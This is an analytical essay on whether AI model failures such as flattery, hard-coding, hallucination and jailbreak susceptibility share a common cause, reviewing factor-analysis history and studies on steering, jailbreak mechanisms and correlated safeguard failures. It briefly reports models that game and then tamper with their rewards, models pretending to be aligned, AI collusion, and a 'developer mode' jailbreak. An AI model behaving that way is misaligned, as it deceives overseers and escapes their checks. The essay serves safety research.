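The classic example of a general factor is human intelligence. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman began a long line of research on why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to a general ability, g. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, g typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in intelligence tests. Petrova and Burden compare their general dimension to g, and it accounts for a similar share of the variance in their data, 60.2%.

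Van der Maas and colleagues point out that such a factor may cause the measurements or only summarise them. The factor behind the readings of several thermometers in different places is temperature, which causes the readings. An economic index summarises many related numbers but doesn't cause any of them. We can't tell from the correlations which kind of factor we have.

Spearman thought he had a test for a general ability. If one factor explains all the correlations, each correlation is a product of two loadings, so the columns of the correlation table are proportional to one another:

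r₁₃ / r₁₄ = r₂₃ / r₂₄

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, used dice to show that this pattern can appear without a general factor. He invented ten "tests", each scored by adding up certain dice. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted towards only one test and 36 counted towards several, but no die counted towards more than five. The correlation between two tests depended only on the dice they shared. For example, one test used 20 dice and another used 21, with five in common, so their expected correlation was:

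r = 5 / √(20 × 21) ≈ 0.244

Thomson and his students threw all 145 dice 36 times, as if testing a class of 36 boys. On Spearman's measure, a value of 1 indicated a general factor. The dice gave 1.04, and 1.01 on a stricter version. Thomson calculated that even 1,000 boys would be too few to tell his dice from a similar set with a general factor. He concluded only that Spearman's calculations couldn't settle whether general ability was real.

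The same thing could happen with model failures. Suppose three independent features of training each affect two failures:

| Feature of training | Flattery | Invented facts | Hard-coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| How carefully raters check facts | Yes | Yes | No |
| How much credit a model gets for admitting defeat | No | Yes | Yes |
| How hard the developer optimises for the graders' scores | Yes | No | Yes |

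If all these effects are equally strong and push in the same direction, every pair of failures has a correlation of 0.5. The first component then explains 67% of the variance (an eigenvalue of 2 out of a total of 3). A single factor with loadings of about 0.71 reproduces the correlations exactly, even though none of the three features affects all three failures.

Thomson later imagined the mind as a large pool of small causes, or "bonds", with each test drawing on some of them at random. If two tests draw on shares p and q of the pool, the expected correlation between them is √(pq). The average correlation of 0.54 in Petrova and Burden's data could therefore arise if each behaviour depended on a random 54% of many small causes. The chance that any given cause would then affect all 37 behaviours is 0.54³⁷, or about one in eight billion.

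Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, defends Spearman by arguing that Thomson's bonds are just general ability cut into pieces, since every bond can contribute to any test. He also points out that √(pq) is a product of two loadings, √p and √q, as in Spearman's model. This is a fair objection to the claim that Thomson's later theory does away with general ability, but it is weaker against the dice experiment, where no die could affect more than five tests.

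For model failures, the disagreement matters less than whether a developer can change each small cause separately. If so, the causes are separate in the interventionist sense, even if adding them up gives one useful number.

Van der Maas and colleagues offer another explanation, mutualism, in which abilities help one another grow. They borrow an equation from population biology:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

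Here xᵢ is a person's level of ability i, aᵢ is how fast it grows, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach by itself. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps it, and the sum covers all the other abilities. Growth stops when:

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Suppose two abilities have independent, equally variable limits, and each helps the other with strength M. The correlation between their final levels is 2M/(1 + M²), so an M of 0.3 gives a correlation of about 0.55 without any common cause. Van der Maas and colleagues show that this kind of mutual help, called mutualism, can produce exactly the same correlations as a single factor if all the interactions are equally strong. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* cites evidence of such help, for example that a larger vocabulary improves reasoning about visual patterns and vice versa.

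Model failures may also reinforce one another. In experiments by Denison and colleagues, models that succeeded at mildly gaming their rewards became more likely to tamper with them later. This effect runs in only one direction, but mutualism doesn't require every effect to run both ways.

Timing may help distinguish mutualism from a common cause. One critic objected that g seems stable from age three, whereas the correlations between abilities should strengthen throughout childhood if the abilities reinforce each other. Van der Maas and colleagues report that two of them have published a rebuttal. Developers can check this more easily in AI models, by saving copies during training and seeing whether the correlations between failures grow.

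### Developers who fix many failures at once

Petrova and Burden acknowledge that their general dimension could arise because developers apply similar training to many failures at once. This could happen even if each failure had its own cause and remedy.

Suppose careful developers make half the models and repair flattery and hard-coding 90% of the time each. Careless developers make the other half and repair each failure 10% of the time. Each repair completely removes one failure without affecting the other, and developers decide on each repair independently of the other. The correlation between flattery and hard-coding is 0.64 across all the models, but zero within each group of developers. The correlation comes from differences in how careful the developers are, not from a fault inside the models that produces both failures.

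The rankings fit this explanation. Anthropic's three models came first, second and fourth, and Mistral's three came last. Closed models averaged 4.05 and open ones 3.41. Petrova and Burden think this gap probably reflects the major companies' greater investment in safety training. Comparing models from the same developer would help check the explanation, but no developer had more than four in the study.

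General capability is another candidate. It correlated at 0.72 with the general dimension in the 19 models for which Petrova and Burden had data, so the two share about 52% of their variance. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9.

Some scenarios do require ability. In one, harmless questions about passwords gradually turn into a request for help taking over someone else's account, and a model has to detect the change before it can refuse. But capable models often come from companies that spend more on safety, so the correlation doesn't show that ability itself improves behaviour. Mistral Large 3 also scored below both of the smaller models in its family.

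EMERGE partly avoids these problems because it compares each model with its own earlier version. But the effective dimensionality it reports still depends on differences between eight models from four developers, and earlier safety training may affect how easily a model changes. The two newest models changed least, though they differ from the others in many ways besides safety training.

Petrova and Burden suggest that future evaluations could test a few well-chosen behaviours instead of all 37. This could work even without a common cause, as long as the correlations persist, but they might not if developers learned which behaviours were tested and trained only on those. Petrova and Burden also suggest that training on one good property may improve others. That requires a causal connection between the behaviours. There is none in the example of the careful developers, so fixing a model's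 flattery would leave its hard-coding unchanged.

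## Which interventions separate one cause from several, and what depends on the answer?

Changing a single model can show whether repairing one failure would repair another, which comparing different models can't. Suppose a developer has one remedy for flattery and another for invented facts. The developer applies each to a separate copy of the model and measures both failures in both copies.

If two failures share a cause, removing it should make both rarer. If a developer can reduce either failure without affecting the other, their causes are at least partly separate. Giving Claude permission to cheat served as such a test, because it reduced Claude's wider misalignment without stopping the cheating.

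When a remedy for one failure leaves another unchanged, this shows only that whatever the remedy changed isn't a cause of the second failure. The two may still share an earlier cause, such as a flawed reward that produced a separate mechanism for each.

### Why one remedy can reduce two failures

A remedy may reduce two failures because it does two things. Suppose a developer tells a model to think carefully and to refuse harmful requests. The first instruction might reduce invented facts, and the second might reduce successful jailbreaks. The combined instruction would then break Woodward's rule that an intervention must not affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the supposed cause.

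A remedy can also hide both symptoms. A model that refuses every request invents no facts and gives no harmful help, but whatever caused those failures may still be there. Testing the model on harmless requests would reveal that it refuses everything. Damage to the model's general ability can also hide the symptoms, since a model that can no longer write coherent text can't give useful instructions for a crime. Researchers also need to test for this loss of ability.

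Side effects are common. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured them in three small open models. They steered each model to reduce hallucination, reduce bias or stop refusing, and then tested its other behaviours. They summarised the side effects as:

entanglement = √[(1/n) Σ (score after − score before)²]

The sum runs over the n tests outside the target behaviour, and squaring keeps rises and falls from cancelling out. Steering against hallucination shifted the models' political views, by up to 25% to the right in some cases and up to 28% to the left in others. Suppressing refusal made moral judgements worse by up to 26%. General damage to the models probably doesn't explain all of this, because the researchers discarded settings that greatly changed a model's predictions on harmless instructions.

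Few people would conclude that invented facts and political opinions have the same cause, especially when the opinions shift in different directions in different models. So a side effect is weak evidence of a shared cause unless a theory predicted its direction. Siu and colleagues claim only to describe the effects.

*Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports something similar. In a Gemma model, activity linked to neighbouring behaviours, such as speculation and overclaiming, helped distinguish steering that did harm from steering that helped, with a balanced accuracy of 71%, against 50% for guessing. Steering against one failure may therefore also change neighbouring behaviours, but the paper adds that this overlap doesn't make them inseparable.

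### Do invented facts and jailbreaks share a cause?

In *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied hallucination remedies to jailbreaks and jailbreak remedies to hallucination. They used four remedies on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, two open models that accept images as well as text. OPERA and VCD reduce hallucination by changing the model's attention, the weight it gives to each part of its input. Goal Prioritization and AdaShield-Static are prompts that help a model resist jailbreaks.

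The table gives LLaVA's results on HallusionBench, a test of hallucination about images, and against one kind of jailbreak.

| Remedy | Intended target | Correct answers | Successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 19.6% | 82.2% |
| OPERA | Hallucination | 42.8% | 34.8% |
| VCD | Hallucination | 35.6% | 30.6% |
| Goal Prioritization | Jailbreaks | 32.4% | 36.4% |
| AdaShield-Static | Jailbreaks | 30.2% | 27.8% |

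Every remedy reduced both hallucinations and jailbreaks. The result held for MiniGPT-4, a second hallucination test and a second kind of jailbreak. OPERA and VCD even stopped more jailbreaks than Goal Prioritization in every comparison. Jin and colleagues conclude that the two failures share a mechanism.

The models answered more questions correctly, so they weren't refusing everything, and no remedy had broken them. But the researchers didn't measure how often the models refused harmless requests, so the models may still have become somewhat too cautious.

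The two prompts also each contain more than one instruction. Goal Prioritization asks the model to write down its thoughts before answering, and AdaShield-Static tells it to examine the image carefully. Either instruction could improve answers about images for reasons unrelated to jailbreaks. Researchers could check this by testing the instruction to look carefully separately from the safety rules. If looking carefully reduced only hallucination and the safety rules reduced only jailbreaks, each prompt would contain two separate remedies.

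OPERA and VCD are better evidence because they contain no safety rules. Perhaps a model that attends to an image more accurately also detects harmful requests more easily. Poor attention to images would then be a shared cause in these models, but it wouldn't explain why a model working only with text invents a birthday.

The study also offers a mathematical argument. It treats a jailbreak as an attempt to minimise one loss and a hallucination as the result of minimising another. For a single output token, these are:

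jailbreak loss = −log p

hallucination loss = −log A + λ Σ log Aⱼ

p is the probability of the harmful output, A is the attention on a chosen part of the input, and the Aⱼ are the attention on the other parts. λ sets how much those other parts count. Jin and colleagues argue that the two losses converge as λ approaches zero. But without the λ term, each loss is the negative logarithm of a share, and it falls to zero when that share reaches 1. A loss that rewarded correct answers would do the same, so this convergence isn't specific to failures.

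Their other theoretical result is that the two losses have similar gradients, meaning that similar changes to the input would reduce both. It holds only when λ is very large, so the two results don't apply to the same version of the loss. In experiments, the gradients were similar at every value of λ from 0.1 to 100, with similarity scores above 0.93 out of 1. However, these experiments used 50 text questions with image input switched off, so the similarity doesn't directly explain why the remedies worked on images.

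In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) looked for the same connection in Llama-3-8B, a text-only model, and found the opposite effect. They trained a small addition to the model on wrong answers to TruthfulQA to get a direction for hallucination, then steered the model away from it. At a steering strength of 3, accuracy on held-out questions rose from 14.4% to 20.2%, but the success rate of one set of harmful requests rose from 0.8% to 27.9%. At a strength of 5, accuracy was 26.1% and the success rate was 74.8%.

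Reducing hallucination made jailbreaks less successful in the image models but made harmful requests more successful in Llama. Both results can be right, because the models and remedies differ. A shared component could even push the two failures in opposite directions. So a developer can't assume that a remedy for one failure will help with the other.

Mahmoud and colleagues traced the effect to attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens. They switched off one head at a time and calculated:

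C = (fall in log-probability of the wrong answer) − (fall in log-probability of the right answer)

If C is positive, the head supports the wrong answer. A similar calculation identified the heads that support refusal, and the two groups overlapped. When the researchers disabled the 20 heads with the most overlap, harmful requests succeeded much more often.

Two failures that use the same heads can still be separable. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to distinguish refusal features from hallucination features within the heads, then protected the refusal features during further training. They report that this preserved refusal without increasing hallucination. If the result holds up, a developer can change one failure without changing the other, and the two have partly separate causes.

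### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

Many explanations of jailbreaks propose a single mechanism, such as weakening the model's internal signal that a request is harmful. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, doubt that one mechanism covers every case. They cite Zou and colleagues, who found that in 90% of successful jailbreaks, the model still represented the request as harmful.

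Their method, LOCA, looks for the smallest internal change that restores refusal in a particular case. It starts with a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. LOCA picks one feature at one token and copies that feature's strength from the refused version into the jailbreak version. To choose the feature, it estimates the effect of each possible change:

predicted change in D = (slope of D along the feature) × (difference in the feature's strength)

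D measures how far the model's predictions for its first output word differ between the two versions. LOCA makes the change that should reduce D most, recalculates, and repeats this up to 20 times.

About six changes were enough on average in Llama-3.1-8B, and three other models needed nine to twelve. Two earlier methods usually failed even after 20 changes, partly because they chose all the changes at once, ignoring how one change alters the effect of the next.

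In one case, the jailbreak told Llama it was in a "developer mode". Two changes in a middle layer restored refusal. One strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature that responds to harmless requests for code. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the jailbreak suppressed a warning and also made the request look like ordinary programming work. A single attack may work in more than one way, as in the two-cause account of jailbreaks.

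The number of changes isn't a count of causes, though. In an earlier layer, stopping the same jailbreak took five changes. The last strengthened a feature that seemed to respond to harmless questions, which makes little sense as a way to restore refusal. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misinterpreted that feature.

LOCA measures refusal by the first token of the answer, so it could also produce answers that start like refusals but are still harmful. In 10% of the Llama cases, the refusal and the harmful answer began with the same word. The researchers therefore checked complete answers in 50 cases, and LOCA still prevented more harmful answers than the earlier methods.

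These results are compatible with a common mechanism. LOCA searches again for each jailbreak, so it could return different features even if all the jailbreaks worked through the same mechanism. It also worked about as well when the researchers matched the tokens of the two versions at random. They suggest that most tokens in a refused request may carry much the same safety signal, which would be some evidence for a common mechanism.

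A better test would take the changes that restored refusal in one case and apply them to other jailbreaks and to harmless requests. If the model then refused most of the jailbreaks and still answered the harmless requests, a common mechanism would be much more plausible.

### Finding where an error enters

Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, proposes interventions along the whole route from prompt to answer. The paper divides this route into seven stores of information, which it calls tapes, and suggests four places to intervene:

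- **Tokenisation:** supply the same text divided into different tokens.
- **Computation:** change a particular activation inside the network.
- **Decoding:** keep the scores for possible next tokens fixed, but change how the system chooses among them.
- **History:** add, remove or corrupt text that the model has already generated.

For each intervention, a researcher measures how much the error rate changes.

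Tokenisation, which people often blame for miscounted letters, doesn't necessarily destroy the information needed to count them. A model that divides DEEPSEEK into DEEP and SEEK could in principle learn how many Ds each token contains and add 1 and 0. Boman suggests testing whether dividing the word differently changes accuracy, whether errors increase with length and repeated letters, and whether a correct spelling in the history improves accuracy while a corrupted one reduces it.

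DeepSeek-R1 counted correctly after it spelled out the word, which fits the idea that spelling helps. This doesn't show that tokenisation caused DeepSeek-V3's mistake, especially since they are different models.

Effects at different points can't be added up either. Suppose a model miscounts 40% of words. A different tokenisation reduces this to 25%, and a correct spelling in the history reduces it to 5%. The reductions of 15 and 35 points add up to 50, which is more than the original 40, so there must be at least 10 words in every 100 that either change alone would fix. Boman likewise warns that a fall in errors doesn't identify a unique root cause. The paper reports no experimental results, so it offers a plan for locating errors but no evidence yet about where they occur.

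### When safeguards fail together

Whether failures share a cause also matters to developers who can't remove the cause and have to rely on safeguards. They often combine several, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask how much the failure conditions of different alignment techniques overlap. They imagine ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures always coincide, all ten fail together in 10% of cases, so nine of the techniques add no protection.

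Real safeguards probably lie somewhere in between. Suppose there are three, and each fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of cases, or 0.1%. Now suppose that a fifth of each one's failures come from a single cause that disables all three at once. That cause is present in 2% of cases. In the other 98%, each safeguard fails independently with probability q:

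0.02 + 0.98q = 0.1, so q ≈ 0.082

P(all three fail) = 0.02 + 0.98q³ ≈ 0.0205

The safeguards now fail together in about 2% of cases, roughly 20 times as often as before. The shared cause also changes which improvements are worth making:

| Situation | All safeguards fail |
|---|---|
| Three independent safeguards | 0.10% |
| Three safeguards with the shared cause | 2.05% |
| The same, after adding seven more that share the cause | 2.00% |
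| The same three, after halving q | 2.01% |
| The same three, after halving the shared cause | 1.05% |

Adding safeguards or improving each one separately hardly reduces the risk of joint failure, while halving how often the shared cause occurs almost halves it. Even if only one in a hundred of each safeguard's failures came from the shared cause, the rate of joint failure would nearly double, from 0.1% to 0.2%.

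This calculation applies to causes that make safeguards fail on the same occasion. A flaw in training could weaken all three safeguards and still leave each to fail independently of the others. Their failures would then have a common origin, but all three would fail together in only 0.1% of cases.

Dung and Mai compare seven techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail:

- developers are unwilling to accept the cost of safety;
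- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly;
- models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned;
- AI systems collude;
- something triggers emergent misalignment;
- judging a task is not much easier than doing it;
- models generalise dangerously from their alignment training.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that threaten it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the high-rated ones. | 5 |
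| AI feedback | Another model rates the answers using written principles. | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides, and a person picks the winner. | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change concepts in a model's activations. | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. | 1, and 2 unclear |
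| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains them on the combined result. | 2 |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the cheapest to use, but five of the seven conditions threaten all three, so combining them may add little protection. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because dangerous generalisation is the only condition that clearly threatens both. Dung and Mai recommend more research on dangerous generalisation because it threatens every technique except Scientist AI.

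They call their analysis exploratory, and some entries are debatable. For example, their table lists iterated amplification as free of problems with deception and collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. The table also doesn't show how likely each condition is, so it can't be used to calculate a rate of joint failure. Two techniques sharing five conditions that almost never occur might fail together less often than two sharing a single common condition.

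Safeguards can also interfere with one another. Steering Llama towards truthfulness weakened its refusals, contrary to the calculation's assumption that adding one safeguard leaves the others unchanged. A developer who added such steering to a model that already refused harmful requests could leave it with less protection.

Developers can measure some of this by running all their safeguards on the same test cases and counting how often they fail together. In 1,000 cases, three independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time should all fail together in about one. With the shared cause, they should all fail together in about 20. Developers could then see that the safeguards weren't independent without knowing the cause, but finding and removing it would take further experiments.
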